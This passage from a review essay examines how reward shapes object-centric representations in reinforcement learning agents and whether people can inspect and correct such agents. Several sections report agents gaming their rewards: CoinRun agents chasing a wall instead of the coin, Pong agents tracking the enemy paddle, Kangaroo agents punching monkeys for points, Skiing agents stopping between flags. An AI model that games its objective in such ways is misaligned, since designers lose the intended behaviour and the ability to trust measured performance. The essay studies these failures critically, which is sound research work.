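Lee and colleagues say that the ellipse gives explainable insights into the robot's actions, and a person can see at a glance where the focus lies. But an ellipse can't follow an object's outline or show which of two objects inside it matters, and the policy still receives faint features from outside it. The method also needs returns that vary, because there are few differences to compare when nearly every attempt earns no reward.

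### Letting reward choose the predictions

Reward can also influence slots without producing object outlines. *Discovering Object-Centric Generalized Value Functions From Pixels* (Nath, Subbaraj and colleagues, 2023) builds on the general value function, which is calculated like ordinary value but with another signal, called a cumulant, in place of the reward. If a cumulant is 1 when the agent reaches an apple and 0 otherwise, the predicted value rises as an agent heading for the apple gets closer, so it roughly measures distance.

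In Nath and colleagues' system, Slot Attention divides the image into five slots, and a small network turns each slot into one cumulant. The agent's main network learns to predict the future total of each cumulant. It then uses the five predictions as extra inputs when it estimates the value of each action.

The system has to discover which cumulants are useful. It trains the main network for several updates with the current cumulants, then measures how well that network predicts the real reward. Because every update is differentiable, the system can work backwards through them to find how different cumulants would have reduced the error. The result is called a meta-gradient. Reward therefore determines what the agent predicts about each slot but doesn't affect the slot's contents, which are learned from reconstruction alone.

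The clearest test is Collect Objects, a small four-room game. The agent earns 5 points for a red object and 10 for a blue one if it has already collected the red one. When the objects changed position every episode, the system learned much faster than both an ordinary agent and an earlier method that discovered cumulants without slots, but the ordinary agent did slightly better when the objects stayed in place.

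To find out what the predictions meant, Nath and colleagues kept the red and blue objects still, moved the agent from square to square and coloured each square by the prediction made there. The prediction linked to each object's slot was higher near that object. They conclude that the system had learned to predict something like a distance to each object, which makes it much more interpretable.

These maps are better evidence than a mask because they concern quantities the agent receives as inputs. However, they come from one small game in which both objects earn points, so the ordinary value estimate should also rise near them. A measure of how well each map distinguished its own object from the other would make the case stronger.

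A map like this also depends on what the agent does. If the agent has learned to avoid pears, a prediction of "pear eaten" will be close to zero even beside a pear. Someone who read the map as a measure of distance would conclude that the agent hadn't detected the pear.

### Slots without reconstruction

Nath and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on finding the objects first, and that Slot Attention puts objects of similar colours in the same slot. A year later, in *Task-Oriented Slot-Based Cumulant Discovery in General Value Functions*, Michalski, Nath and colleagues objected to training the slots by reconstruction. They argue that reconstruction distinguishes objects only by matching pixels and can fill slots with objects irrelevant to the task.

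They removed the reconstruction loss and trained the slot encoder with the meta-gradient, so that reward affected both the cumulants and the contents of the slots. They also had to rematch cumulants to predictions during training, because Slot Attention's random initialization can change the order of the slots.

On Collect Objects and a game of avoiding moving obstacles, the new version performed about as well as one that kept reconstruction and had the same other improvements. This doesn't show that the slots became more meaningful. The paper presents no masks from the new slots and no maps like those in the earlier study. Without the decoder, a person could inspect only the attention shares.

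Slots still compete for positions in the image, but the positions a slot wins don't have to form an object. The slots only have to yield cumulants that help the agent estimate reward. Michalski and colleagues warn that such slots may be less useful for other tasks.

Chapin, Dellandrea and Chen (2026), in *STORM*, report that training a robot's slots and policy together from the start often produces unstable or degenerate slots. They instead train the slots first, to reconstruct features and match the names of objects. The slots then continue to adapt to the robot's images through their own visual losses, but the policy's errors can't change them. STORM learns from demonstrations, which show the right action at every step. Reward usually gives much less information about what the agent should have done, so slots trained on reward alone could easily be worse.

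### Merging fragments that behave as one

Agnew and Domingos (2020), in *Relevance-Guided Modeling of Object Dynamics for Reinforcement Learning*, start with too many objects and look for a smaller set suited to the task. An existing segmentation program cuts each frame into fragments, with settings that make it split objects rather than merge them. A tracker then links fragments from frame to frame. The system picks two of these tracks at random, treats them as one object and retrains its models of the scene. It keeps a merger if this lowers the total error on held-out data:

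$$O(M)=E_D+E_R+E_V$$

$E_D$ is the error in predicting how objects move, $E_R$ the error in predicting reward and $E_V$ the error in predicting value. If the three errors are 0.30, 0.10 and 0.20 before a merger and 0.22, 0.10 and 0.18 after it, the total falls from 0.60 to 0.50 and the search keeps the merger. Trying every combination would take too long, so the search finds a small set of objects, which may not be the smallest.

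The main tests use a simulated table with three balls. The agent controls one and has to touch or avoid the other two. In the harder versions, the colours and sizes of all the balls change after every episode. The table gives mean scores:

| Agent | Gather | Gather, new looks | Avoid | Avoid, new looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 29.0 | 29.3 | −20.0 | −32.3 |
| A2C, a standard agent, after 100,000 steps | 35.3 | 38.0 | −12.0 | −15.7 |
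| Object agent without mergers, after 2,000 steps | 76.0 | 34.7 | −13.0 | −25.3 |
| Object agent with mergers, after 2,000 steps | 103.3 | 62.0 | −17.7 | −8.5 |

When the balls looked the same across episodes, merging made no clear difference, since the gathering scores varied widely between runs and the avoidance score was slightly worse. When their appearance changed, merging helped a lot. The system could recognise this episode's small green ball as last episode's large purple one because it behaved the same way.

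It is unclear how much reward contributed to this, because Agnew and Domingos did not test a version that merged fragments by motion alone, and motion may be enough to identify the ball that responds to the agent's actions. Their pictures from four Atari games show that the system found compact sets of objects despite colourful backgrounds and changing score digits, which they count as distractions.

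The system is nevertheless the easiest of these to interpret. It describes each object by its position, velocity and acceleration, and records which objects touch, so nobody needs a probe to find out what a number means. It is interpretable because the researchers chose these quantities, and it would be even if reward played no part in the mergers.

### An object that always appears beside the reward

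The tree trunks were a favourable case because people and the critic could be expected to pick out the same thing. Agreement is less likely when something else always accompanies the reward. In the video game CoinRun, an agent has to dodge obstacles and collect a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

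The critic's value estimates were wrong in a similar way. Langosco and colleagues compared the estimates on 950 images and found high values at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was present. A map of the pixels that influenced the value highlighted the wall at least as much as the coin.

Melnik and colleagues' method would probably outline the wall for such a critic. If the critic gives 0.9 to any image with the wall and 0.1 to any without it, a mask over the wall brings the replace and inject losses to zero. Adding the coin to the mask changes neither loss and increases the size penalty, so the best mask leaves it out.

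A mask like that is further from what the designers meant by the task, but it is more informative than a neat outline of the coin, because anyone who expected to see the coin would know that something had gone wrong. But if the critic depended on both the wall and the coin, the mask would cover both and look like a slightly careless outline of the coin.

The mask still wouldn't explain the agent's actions. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the agent ran through all 114 times it reached the wall, even though the critic's value was highest just before it. The policy had apparently learned to move right, which doesn't correspond to any object in the image.

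An accurate mask can also fail to show which property of an object the agent is following. In another experiment, the same researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem 89 per cent of the time. A mask from training could have outlined the yellow line perfectly without showing that the agent was following its colour.

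Varying the training levels did more to solve the CoinRun problem than any change to the masks could. Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the failures. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original result and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find coins anywhere in the level. When the coin is not always next to the wall, distinguishing the two helps the critic predict reward, and a mask based on the critic can distinguish them too.

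### A reward that needs two objects

Suppose the apple earns a point only if the yard also contains a basket. The critic gives 0.9 to an image with both objects and 0.1 to any other. Suppose also that the low-value image has neither object and the mask covers only the apple. Removing the apple from the high-value image lowers its value to 0.1, so the replace loss is zero. Pasting the apple into the low-value image doesn't raise its value, so the inject loss is 0.64. Only a mask that covers both objects brings both losses to zero.

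The inject loss is therefore essential here, but the finished mask looks the same as a mask over two trunks that each give reward on their own. A person would have to remove one object at a time to tell the cases apart. The value falls after the first removal if both objects are necessary, and stays high if either is enough. The mask also depends on which low-value images are used. If most of them already contain a basket, pasting in the apple is enough to raise the value, and the basket may disappear from the mask.

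Cumulants can't easily express such a rule either. In Collect Objects, the blue object gives a reward only after the agent has collected the red one, but the blue object's cumulant is computed from a single slot, which may not indicate whether the agent has the red one. The main network, which also receives the whole image, has to learn the order. The two maps show that the agent has information about both objects, but not that it has learned this rule.

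Agnew and Domingos's system uses a separate model to predict reward from each pair of objects that touch, then averages the predictions. Replacing these models with a single one lowered the score on the basic gathering task from 103.3 to 44.5. But if a chest opens and earns the agent a point only when the agent has a key, and the agent has one in half of its contacts with the chest, the model for that pair may predict 0.5 for every contact, with or without the key.

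Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a game of this kind with twice as many chests as keys, then tested it with twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, even though half the keys were useless. A mask from training that highlighted keys would have been accurate, but a person would naturally have assumed that the agent collected them to open chests.

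Two objects may also share one slot. In *MicroHookACT*, Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained a robot to pass a tiny needle through a loop about 50 micrometres wide. When the only training signal was a human demonstrator's actions, several slots tended not to settle on separate objects. The researchers therefore used one slot for both the needle tip and the loop. The robot succeeded in 96.7 per cent of trials, but blanking the shared slot can't show whether an error came from misjudging the needle or the loop. Lee and colleagues acknowledge a related limit of their single ellipse, which can't focus on two distant places at once, as a robot with two arms might need to.

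### An object that matters to people but earns nothing

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes a robot that earns reward only for moving a box and will probably knock over a vase. The vase has no effect on the reward, so it doesn't need to affect the critic's prediction. Including it in Melnik and colleagues' mask would only increase the size penalty, so the better their method works, the more reliably it leaves out the vase.

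The slots that Nath and colleagues train by reconstruction would probably include the vase if it had a distinctive colour. Michalski and colleagues removed the loss that would have made their slots include it. In Agnew and Domingos's system, whether the vase is a separate object depends mostly on motion. Merging it with the table may do no harm while it stands still, but if the robot sometimes knocks it over, keeping it separate helps the system predict its movement.

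Designers could add a penalty for breaking the vase, which would make the vase relevant to reward. But *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* points out that people may not be able to foresee and penalise every disruption. It also considers a general penalty for changing the environment. That would protect the vase only if the measure of change includes the vase, so the measure can't rely on a representation that has discarded everything that doesn't affect reward. *Aligning Robot and Human Representations* (2023) states the broader requirement that a representation should capture every aspect of the task relevant to what the person really wants.

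STORM, though developed for better control, suggests a practical way to include such objects. It starts its slots from the names of objects, which it takes from the nouns in the robot's instruction. An instruction to move the box wouldn't mention the vase, but Chapin and colleagues always add "robot arm" to the list of names, and they could add "vase" in the same way. The vase would then have a slot intended for it regardless of the reward, provided somebody had thought to name it.

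## Treating objects as the same because they lead to the same reward

Reward can also determine which things an agent treats as the same. If the pear in the yard earned a point, as the apple does, an agent that only collects points would not need to distinguish them and could use one description for both. Agnew and Domingos merged fragments that moved as one object, whereas the methods below merge different things, or whole situations, because they have the same consequences.

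### What bisimulation merges

The formal version of this idea is bisimulation, which sorts the states of a task into groups. Two states $s$ and $t$ may share a group only if, for every action $a$ and every group $G$,

$$R(s,a)=R(t,a),\qquad \sum_{s'\in G}P(s'|s,a)=\sum_{s'\in G}P(s'|t,a)$$

Here $R$ is the reward and $P$ is the probability of the next state. For two states to be equivalent, every action must give the same reward in both and lead to each group of equivalent states with the same probability. The next states can differ, as long as they are equivalent too. *Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments* (2019) gives the example of a grouping that depends on where the dishes in a room are and how dirty they are, but not on the wallpaper.

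Putting every state in a group of its own also satisfies the definition, so the useful grouping is the coarsest one.

A smaller example can be worked by hand. The agent is in a narrow passage where it can step forward or wait, and waiting earns no points and changes nothing. The apple and the pear now earn 1 point each, and eating either ends the game. A rock blocks the way, but a painted tile doesn't. Neither earns points, and each has an apple behind it.

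| What is ahead | Reward for stepping forward | What comes next |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | 1 | Game over |
| Pear | 1 | Game over |
| Rock | 0 | Rock still ahead |
| Painted tile | 0 | Apple ahead |

Sorting by immediate reward puts the apple and the pear in one group, and the rock, the tile and the finished game in another. The next step is to check where each action leads. Stepping forward from the tile leads to the fruit group, while stepping forward from the rock leads nowhere new, so the tile needs its own group. Repeating this check produces no more splits. With a discount of 0.9, the best achievable values are 1 for the apple and the pear, 0.9 for the tile and 0 for the rock.

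The rock stays in the same group as the finished game because an agent stuck behind a rock, like one whose game has ended, will never earn reward again.

Suppose a second task pays only for apples. The groups then depend on which task one asks about:

| Task | Groups |
|---|---|
| Both fruits pay | apple and pear; tile; rock and game over |
| Only apples pay | apple; tile; pear, rock and game over |
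| Both tasks must agree | apple; pear; tile; rock and game over |

Merging states in this way doesn't reduce the agent's reward. Gelada, Kumar and colleagues (2019) prove a version of this for learned vectors in *DeepMDP*. If a model predicts rewards and its own next vector perfectly, it never gives the same vector to two states with different values, at least for policies whose values change smoothly enough from one vector to the next.

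Exact grouping is brittle, though. If the pear were worth 0.95, it would need a separate group. *Bisimulation Makes Analogies in Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls exact grouping generally impractical in continuous state spaces for this reason. A common remedy, which Rosas (2026), in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*, builds on, is to measure how far two states are from being equivalent:

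$$d(s,t)=\max_a\Big(|R(s,a)-R(t,a)|+\gamma\,W_d\big(P(\cdot|s,a),P(\cdot|t,a)\big)\Big)$$

The term $W_d$ is the distance between the next states or, if there are several possible next states, the smallest average distance over all ways of pairing them. The apple and the cheaper pear are 0.05 apart, while the rock and the tile are 0.9 apart, so a developer could merge the first pair and keep the second separate. Rosas proposes starting with coarse groups and refining them once the remaining learning error is smaller than the error caused by merging. An inspector would then find different groups at different stages of training.

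### From states to objects

All of these groups contain whole states. "Apple ahead" and "pear ahead" describe the agent's situation, and the definition doesn't refer to individual objects. A yard with a rock in a far corner, where it blocks nothing, is equivalent to the same yard with a tile there, even though a rock and a tile are different kinds of thing. Establishing that two objects are the same therefore requires comparing them across all the situations in which they could appear.

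Wolfe and Barto take this further step in *Defining Object Types and Options Using MDP Homomorphisms*. For one object at a time, they look for the smallest model that predicts a chosen property of that object, such as its position. Two objects have the same type if they can share that model. The comparison may also relabel actions, which plain bisimulation doesn't allow. An apple on the agent's left can then match one on its right, with "left" in one case relabelled as "right" in the other.

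In tests with three toy blocks, the algorithm found two types when blue blocks were more slippery than the rest. When every block stuck to blocks of its own colour, it found only one type, even though any block might be easy or hard to lift depending on its neighbours. When only blue and green blocks stuck to their own colour, it grouped those two colours as one type and the other colours as another. A person who knew the rules would probably sort the blocks the same way.

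But Wolfe and Barto assume that someone has already specified which pixels or features belong to which object. They also define type only relative to a task, so two objects can have the same type for tasks about location and different types for tasks about colour. In the yard, a slot model would have to find the objects first, and any object it missed or merged with another would also be missing or merged when objects are grouped by type.

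### Learning the groups from images

The hand calculation needs a complete list of states and consequences. Lehnert, Frank and Littman (2022), in *Reward-Predictive Clustering*, replaced the list with neural networks that learn from recorded play. They look for a function $\phi$ that assigns each image to a group, such that the group alone is enough to predict the rewards of any sequence of actions:

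$$f\big(\phi(s),a_1,\dots,a_n\big)=\mathbb{E}\big[(r_1,\dots,r_n)\,|\,s,a_1,\dots,a_n\big]$$

The algorithm starts with every image in one group. It trains a network to predict immediate rewards and splits the images by those predictions. It then trains another network to predict which group comes next, and uses that network to estimate how often the agent will visit each group in the future, counting later visits less. These discounted counts are called successor features. The algorithm puts images with different counts into different groups, and the process repeats until the groups stop changing.

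In the passage, the first split separates fruit from everything else. With a discount of 0.4, an agent that starts at the rock and always steps forward never leaves the "everything else" group, so its counts are 0 for fruit and 1 + 0.4 + 0.16 + … = 1.67 for everything else. If the same agent starts at the tile, it reaches the fruit after one step and then the finished game, so its counts are 0.4 for fruit and 1.27 for everything else. Because these counts differ, the rock and the tile go into separate groups.

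Lehnert and colleagues prove that the algorithm ends with approximately the smallest number of groups that still predicts every reward sequence. The proof relies on the algorithm never undoing a split and never separating states with the same expected reward sequences. It requires a discount below 0.5, a small enough threshold for treating two counts as equal, and predictions that are always accurate to within half that threshold. In practice, nobody can check the last condition. The algorithm worked with much higher discounts than the proof allows.

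The main test was a combination lock with three dials, which the agent saw as images of handwritten digits. The agent earned a reward when the left and middle dials both showed 9. The right dial was broken and had no effect on the reward. The algorithm sorted the 1,000 possible combinations into exactly 100 groups, one for each pair of digits on the left and middle dials. It had to set aside less than 0.5 per cent of the data, which it had put in tiny spurious groups.

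A person could easily name one of these groups, for example "left dial 4, middle dial 7", after looking at a few of its images, because the handwriting and the right digit would vary while the other two digits stayed the same. However, Lehnert and colleagues point out that the groups don't represent that the dials turn independently. The group for 4 and 7 has no more in common with the group for 4 and 8 than with any other, so the algorithm has identified the relevant combinations of digits but not the individual dials.

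### When the groups work for another task

Because the groups record only which states are equivalent, an agent may be able to reuse them when the rewards and the effects of its actions change. Lehnert and colleagues tested this on three altered locks. They froze the network that assigns images to groups and trained only a final layer on top of it. For comparison, they trained one agent from scratch and another that started with everything learned on the original lock.

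In the first variant, one action swapped the left and middle digits, and the winning combination was 5 and 6. In the second, the middle dial turned the other way, and the combination was 7 and 4. The left and middle digits still mattered in both variants, and the agent with frozen groups did best. An agent that started from the old solution did worse than one that started from scratch, because it first had to unlearn its old behaviour.

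The third variant broke the left dial and required 9 on the other two. The frozen groups depended on the left digit, which no longer mattered, and left out the right digit, which did. Even so, the agent with frozen groups had its largest advantage in this variant. It learned to set the middle dial to 9 and then turn the right dial until it got the reward.

Someone who saw only this success could easily conclude that the agent was reading the right-hand dial, but its representation had discarded that dial. Reusing a representation is reliable when the new task depends on the same distinctions as the old one. Otherwise, as Lehnert and colleagues acknowledge, it may or may not work. It worked here because this lock happened to allow a strategy that didn't need the missing digit.

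### Discarding moving backgrounds

A finite list of groups suits a lock with 100 relevant combinations but not a moving robot. *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (Freed, Singh and colleagues, 2026) introduced VIBES, which learns a continuous vector instead. The paper's definition groups histories of images and actions rather than single states, since one image may not show everything that matters.

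VIBES takes over most of the design of Dreamer, the family of agents that includes DreamerV3, but removes the requirement to redraw the image. Its vector $z_t$ has to predict the reward and the next vector. A second network, the adversary, tries to predict the same next vector from the full history $h$. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \log\frac{p(z_t|z_{t-1},a_{t-1})}{p_{\text{adv}}(z_t|h)}+\log p(r_t|z_t,a_t)\right]$$

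If the ordinary prediction gives the actual next vector a probability of 0.3 and the adversary gives it 0.6, the first term is log(0.3/0.6), or about −0.69. The previous vector must have lost something useful that was still in the history, and training pushes the encoder to keep it. If both probabilities are 0.6, the term is 0.

This objective does not penalise a vector for keeping the whole background, as Freed and colleagues note. The pressure to discard information comes from a fixed amount of noise that they add to the vector, which limits how much it can hold. Their proof that the best solution is a bisimulation also requires perfect predictions, which the noise makes impossible. Whether VIBES ignores distractions therefore has to be tested by experiment.

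They tested it on six simulated control tasks with videos playing in the background, changing body colours and a moving camera:

| Agent | Mean return |
|---|---|
| VIBES | 701 |
| VIBES without the adversary | 606 |
| HRSSM, the best earlier method | 599 |
| VIBES trained to redraw the image instead | 417 |
| DreamerV3 | 277 |
| DBC, an earlier bisimulation method | 68 |

The comparison between 701 and 417 is the most useful because only the training objective changed. But redrawing the image did better on one of the six tasks. The last row also shows that aiming for bisimulation does not guarantee success.

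Freed and colleagues also compared the vectors for images from a cube-lifting task set in front of 88 different indoor scenes. For each image, they found the five images from other episodes with the most similar vectors. The share of these neighbours with the same background scene was 40.9 per cent for DreamerV3 and 8.0 per cent for VIBES. Chance would give about 1.1 per cent, so VIBES had discarded much of the background but not all of it. DreamerV3 still did about as well on the task, with roughly three times as many learned parameters.

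On a task where a jointed arm reaches for a target, images with neighbouring vectors often showed the same arrangement of arm and target, rotated around the centre. Grouping these images makes sense for control because the same joint movements solve all of them. But the vector might no longer show whether the arm was pointing towards a person or away from them.

VIBES represents the whole scene with one vector. Its insensitivity to backgrounds is good evidence about what the agent ignores, but no part of the vector corresponds specifically to the cube or the gripper.

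### Categories from appearance, behaviour from reward

Yi and colleagues' hybrid agent groups objects into categories, such as cow and zombie, by their appearance rather than their consequences. It has a separate small network for each category.

An object discovery model first cuts patches out of images from 100,000 steps of random play. A standard method compresses the patches, and k-means sorts them into a fixed number of clusters. The researchers chose four clusters for Hunter and eight for Crafter, too few for each of Crafter's 18 kinds of thing to have its own category. Reward trains the image encoder and the category networks, so it determines how the agent responds to a category such as zombies but doesn't affect which patches are assigned to it.

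For the things in the passage, this would probably produce the opposite of a bisimulation. The apple and the pear look different, so each would get its own network, even when both are worth a point. A tile painted to look like stone could share a network with the rock, and that network would have to use reward to learn when the agent can walk on.

The separate networks helped the agent handle new combinations. After training with one cow and one zombie, it did slightly better on a board with four of each than an agent trained on that board. An agent with a single network for all categories that had seen cows and zombies only on separate boards failed almost completely when they appeared together.

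This agent is easier to inspect than VIBES because a person can look at the patches in a cluster, name the cluster and switch off its network. Reward played no part in forming the clusters. Yi and colleagues did not test the agent on objects that look unlike anything in training. They suggest that an agent would have to interact with such objects first and infer their categories from what happened, which would make the grouping depend on consequences again.

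### Would people recognise the groups?

The case for expecting people to understand groups with shared consequences has four steps:

1. People sort things largely by what those things do, and not only by how they look.
2. Methods such as bisimulation put things together only if they have the same consequences.
3. The agent's groups will therefore tend to match groups that people already have.
4. People understand an agent more easily if it uses groups they already have.

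The first step is plausible. Wolfe and Barto mention that cups hold liquid and chairs are for sitting on. Abel (2020), in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, observes that a hiker gains a lot from treating certain patterns of light as a tree not to walk into, and from telling others about it. Pigeons also generalise in this way. *Macphail (1987) Revisited* describes pigeons that learned to choose a circle after seeing either a red light or a vertical line. When they later learned to choose a blue light after the red light, they tended to choose the blue light after the vertical line too.

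Experiments with people give the first step weaker support. In *Generalization and False Memory in an Acquired Equivalence Paradigm*, Bowman, de Araujo Sanchez and colleagues (2021) taught students that two men lived in the same city and that one of them took holidays at, say, the beach, then asked where the other man went on holiday. Students were more likely to give the matching answer when the two faces looked more alike, so they generalised from appearance as well as from the shared city. However, living in the same city is a much weaker link than having the same effect on one's goals.

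da Silva Castanheira, He and colleagues (2026), in *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning*, studied goals directly. People planned routes through mazes and reported how aware they had been of each obstacle. They were more aware of obstacles that mattered for the route, as the argument predicts. But they also tended to notice irrelevant obstacles that lay close to relevant ones. So usefulness shapes what people represent, and so does layout, which plays no part in a bisimulation unless it affects reward.

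The second step is true by definition, but only for consequences that the agent's reward measures. The third step fails because people care about many consequences at once. They would not group a rock with a finished game, or with a pear just because today's task rewards only apples. The groups also change whenever the task does. Freed and colleagues say that VIBES must relearn its representation when the reward changes, and an inspector would have to learn the new groups too.

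Like a mask derived from reward, bisimulation leaves out whatever doesn't affect the reward, such as the vase that a box-moving robot might knock over. A person can compare a mask with the image and see that it doesn't cover the vase, but can't spot the omission from a group number or a vector.

For the fourth step, none of the studies of clustering, VIBES or object categories asked people to interpret the groups or use them to predict an agent's behavior. The combination lock comes closest to a readable result, but its designers built it around two digits that anyone can name.

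If merging leaves an agent with only an object's group, the agent has to treat all members of that group alike. Someone who finds the apple and the pear in one group therefore knows, without further experiment, that the agent's choices can't depend on which fruit it is, even if the grouping makes no sense to them. A relevance weight usually can't give an inspector such precise knowledge about the agent.

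### Several rewards, or more than reward

One reply is that these objections apply only to a single reward. When states had to match under both tasks in the passage, the apple and the pear fell into separate groups. Adding a task can split groups but never merge them, so an agent with many tasks should end up with distinctions closer to those people make.

How the method uses the tasks also affects which objects it merges. *Bisimulation Makes Analogies in Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* treats each pair of a state and a goal as a task. Under the basic definition, "apple ahead, apple wanted" and "pear ahead, pear wanted" are equivalent because stepping forward succeeds in both. This helps transfer a skill, but it merges the two fruits again. The method separates them only if it compares the states under the same goal, for every goal.

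The other reply is to predict more than reward. Wolfe and Barto replace the reward with any chosen property of an object, and the groups then work for every reward that depends on that property alone. In the passage, predicting the agent's position would separate the rock from the tile even without any points, since stepping forward moves the agent in only one case. *Learning Abstract and Transferable Representations for Planning* (2022) uses this kind of rule, giving objects the same type when the same skills have similar effects on them.

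*Joint Discovery of Object and Action Symbols through Effect Prediction* (2026) applies the idea to a robot that handles objects at random and learns to predict what it will see and feel. When the robot met an unfamiliar object, it tried a few interactions and matched the object to a known category by their effects. Skills transferred better this way than when it matched by appearance alone. When Wolfe and Barto say that cups hold liquid, they mean something closer to an effect on objects than to a score, so this version fits the first step of the argument better. But the improvement then comes from the physical effects, and reward plays no part in it.

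Finer groups are not always clearer, either. If one of the tasks rewarded the agent for describing the wallpaper, every pattern would need its own groups, and with enough tasks each state would end up in a group by itself. Whoever chooses the tasks or the properties determines which distinctions the groups preserve.

There can also be more groups than a person can learn. If a second task made the lock's right dial matter, the 100 groups would become 1,000. A representation with one slot for each dial would need only ten values per slot, or 30 in all, and a person could read the dials one at a time. Lehnert and colleagues leave open how to learn such a division from images. The model would have to find the dials as separate objects, which it had not learned to do from rewards alone.

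## Whether people can inspect and correct agents built on objects

Several researchers have given their agents objects that already have names and positions, which avoids the problem of finding objects. If people struggle to understand an agent even when all its objects are correctly labelled, better slots won't be enough to make agents understandable.

### From named objects to a decision tree

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, introduced agents called SCoBots, short for Successive Concept Bottlenecks Agents. A concept bottleneck is a layer of human-named quantities through which all information must pass before a decision. A bird classifier with a bottleneck might first estimate wing colour and beak length, then name the species from those estimates alone. Earlier bottlenecks described single objects,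 but game-playing agents also need to know how objects relate to one another. A SCoBot therefore has two bottlenecks in a row:

$$\text{image}\ \xrightarrow{\ \omega\ }\ \text{objects}\ \xrightarrow{\ \mu\ }\ \text{relations}\ \xrightarrow{\ \rho\ }\ \text{action}$$

The first step, $\omega$, lists the objects with properties such as class, position, previous position, size and colour. The second, $\mu$, applies hand-written formulas, such as the vertical distance between two objects or the speed of one. Their outputs, such as a distance of 15 pixels, are much easier to read than the links in a relational encoder like ROCA's, where every link is a learned vector.

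The third step, $\rho$, starts as a small neural network that learns from reward. The researchers then convert the network into a decision tree, which selects an action through a series of yes-or-no tests. In the game Skiing, one tree steered right because the horizontal distance between the skier and the left flag was more than 15 pixels.

Saulières lists 27 works that use trees to make a policy interpretable, more than use any other form. In 17 of them, the tree imitates an existing policy. Such a tree explains the original policy only where both choose the same action, so the explanation is most reliable when the tree itself is used to play the game.

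A tree can also become too large to read. Twenty objects form 190 pairs, and each pair can have several relations. SCoBots therefore let a person delete objects, properties, relations or actions. In Pong, the person might delete the score display and all the colours.

After 20 million frames of training on each of nine Atari games, SCoBots performed about as well as, or better than, ordinary agents that learned from the image. Delfosse and colleagues did not test them on games like Ms. Pac-Man, where the agent has to find its way through a maze that a list of objects might not include.

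### The shortcut in Pong

In Pong, the agent and a simple program each control a paddle and hit a ball back and forth, and each scores when the other misses. SCoBots beat the program by 17.2 points on average, while a player that moves at random loses by 20.7.

When Delfosse and colleagues read a SCoBot's tree, they found a move that depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles and apparently not much on the ball. They then discovered that the enemy paddle follows the ball's height with a slight delay. In 100,000 frames of random play, the two heights had a correlation of 0.996, so a straight-line prediction of the ball's height from the enemy paddle's would miss less than 1 per cent of the variation. The ball also flickers, which may make the paddle the more dependable guide.

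Importance maps, which mark the parts of an image that most influence a network, had not revealed this. For agents that learned from images, the maps highlighted both paddles and the ball, as expected for a good player. When Delfosse and colleagues made the enemy paddle invisible but let it keep playing, both the image-based agents and the SCoBots dropped to the level of random play.

The maps may have been right, since an agent might use the enemy paddle to decide where to move and the ball for something else, such as timing. But a map that highlights all three objects can't show what the agent uses each one for. The tree was more specific, because it contained the distance to the enemy where a person would expect the distance to the ball.

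To correct the fault, the researchers removed the enemy from the list of objects, which also removed every relation that involved it:

| Agent | Ordinary Pong | Pong with the enemy hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Image-based network | 16.4 | Level of random play |
| SCoBot with all objects | 17.2 | Level of random play |
| SCoBot without the enemy | 17.5 | Still able to play |

The difference between 17.2 and 17.5 is well within the variation between runs, so the correction cost nothing in the ordinary game.

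Training on the game's score alone couldn't have produced this correction, because an agent that followed the enemy scored as well as one that followed the ball. A relevance weight or a critic-guided mask learned from the same games could therefore have picked out the enemy too. That might have helped reveal the shortcut, but a high weight on an opponent looks reasonable. Someone had to know that playing Pong means hitting the ball, and notice that the agent's decision didn't depend on it. A person who knows this can also change the reward. When Delfosse and colleagues penalised the agent for the vertical distance between its paddle and the ball, it learned to play without relying on the enemy.

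Both corrections were easy to make because the objects came from OCAtari, a tool that supplies the names and coordinates of objects in Atari games, rather than from a slot model. In a slot model, "the enemy" would be an unlabelled vector. Before deleting it, a person would have to check that its slot held the whole paddle and kept holding it from frame to frame. Even after the deletion, the ball's slot might still contain the enemy's position.

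### When the reward is wrong

Kangaroo, another of the nine games, has a flawed reward, whereas in Pong the reward was right and the agent earned it in an unintended way. The player is a mother kangaroo who is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue her joey from monkeys, but punching monkeys earns more points than climbing, so agents tend to stay on the bottom floor and punch. A person could see what such an agent does by reading its tree, but deleting a misleading object wouldn't help, because the agent has correctly learned which actions earn the most points.

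Delfosse and colleagues instead used the named objects to define an extra reward for moving the kangaroo up and in the right direction along each floor. The SCoBots with this reward completed the level far more often, and their average game score rose from 2,777 to 4,050, compared with 3,035 for a human player. These SCoBots also had a shorter list of properties and actions, so the extra reward may not account for the whole gain in score.

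A reward made of readable parts can still go wrong. In Skiing, the researchers first rewarded the agent based on its distance from the flags it had to pass between. The agent learned to stop between two flags, so the researchers added a reward for speed. With both rewards and a shorter list of properties, SCoBots scored −6,530 on average, compared with −23,004 for SCoBots without this guidance and −4,336 for a human. The mistake was easy to understand and repair because the reward used named quantities, but someone first had to watch the agent make it.

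Deleting quantities can also lower an agent's score. In Boxing, the average score was 97.1 with the full list and 69.0 with the shortened one. The deleted items included the objects' previous positions and speeds, which an agent could well need to anticipate an opponent's movements.

Delfosse and colleagues conclude that SCoBots allow domain experts to understand and regulate an agent's behaviour efficiently. But they chose the deletions themselves and simulated the expert feedback, so their results show only that the people who built the system could find and correct faults in it. An outside expert would have to do this without knowing how the system was built or where to look.

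### Hiding everything except the objects

An agent can also avoid the Pong shortcut without readable objects. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025) kept an ordinary image-based network and blacked out everything outside the objects' bounding boxes, which again came from OCAtari. Their method is called OCCAM but is unrelated to the OCCAM of Rubinstein and colleagues.

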